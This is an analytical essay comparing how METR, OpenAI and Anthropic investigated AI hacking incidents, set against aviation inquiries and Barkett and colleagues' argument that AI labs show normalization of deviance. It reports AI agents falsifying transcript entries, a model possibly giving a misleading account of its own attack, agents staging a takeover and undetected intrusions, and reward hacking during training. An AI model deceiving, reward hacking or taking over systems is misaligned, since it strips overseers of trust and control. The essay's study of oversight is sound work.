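METR's three investigators spent six days on site and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, whereas the ATSB interviewed about 40 people at Qantas besides the crew. METR's team could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its account was misleading. A small share of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, apparently as experiments. METR admitted that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some judgements in the drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. The NTSB has less need for such tact because it can investigate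 without an invitation.

METR had argued for a stronger form of review before it began this one. According to The Decoder, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data. OpenAI let METR do neither for the main model. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks at first, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. METR published a report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, but it covered how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes it as separate from METR's probe of the hacking incidents.

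The companies also differ in how far back they traced the causes. OpenAI's report stops mostly at technical causes. It names the advice of 27 June but not the reasons for it, and leaves the company's handling of such incidents to a review that was still under way. Anthropic went one step further back, describing a choice between two versions of a product and admitting that it had favored usability. But it did not explain why it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. An investigator who went as far back as the ATSB did at Qantas would ask who had set that pace and what they knew about the consequences. Companies that investigate themselves have an unstated stop rule, because the people who would have to answer such questions usually approve the report.

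### Are the laboratories drifting?

One possible explanation is "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how an organisation gets used to breaching its own safety standards because nothing bad happens, even if nobody is reckless. Vaughan studied the loss of Challenger. Engineers saw erosion on the shuttle's O-rings, but the shuttle came back, and they gradually came to accept the erosion.

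Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI laboratories are going the same way. They describe four mechanisms and match each to the industry:

- Production pressure makes those who urge caution prove their case. The laboratories are racing each other, and the United States is racing China.
- Past success gives false assurance. A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster makes the next release easier to approve.
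- The structure of an organisation keeps safety information from the people who make decisions, as when safety teams and product teams work apart.
- Oversight loses its independence. The laboratories write and enforce most of their own rules, much as Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's certification work on the 737 MAX.

Barkett and colleagues drew their mechanisms from Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX, which they chose because investigators had documented them so thoroughly. They acknowledge that three disasters can show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They also take as support a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered. But if the dynamics are everywhere, finding them at an AI laboratory reveals little about its risk. Barkett and colleagues concede that "consistency is not proof", and that the same evidence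 fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

They propose a better test, in which researchers could date the published revisions to a laboratory's safety policies and check what preceded them. The revisions should follow new information about safety if the laboratory is learning, and should loosen the policies after competitors' moves if it is drifting.

The two investigations provide evidence on both sides. Anthropic accepted the second version of Mythos 5 partly because it scored about as well as the previous model, Mythos Preview. Standards can slip this way, since each model needs only to be about as good as the last. But Anthropic had also discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February after seeing signs of reward hacking, then spent a month in the spring fixing its training tasks. Those decisions are stronger evidence than the August reforms because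 the company made them before it knew of any intrusion.

Anthropic's undetected intrusions don't fit Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance well, because people have to see a deviation before they can get used to it. OpenAI's case fits better, since its staff saw the agents' behaviour at least twice before they discovered the takeover on 5 July. How well it fits depends on why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June. If they thought that agents in hacking tests always behave like this, they had come to accept the deviation, as the shuttle's engineers did, but if they misread the alert, they made an ordinary mistake. A short interview could establish which it was.
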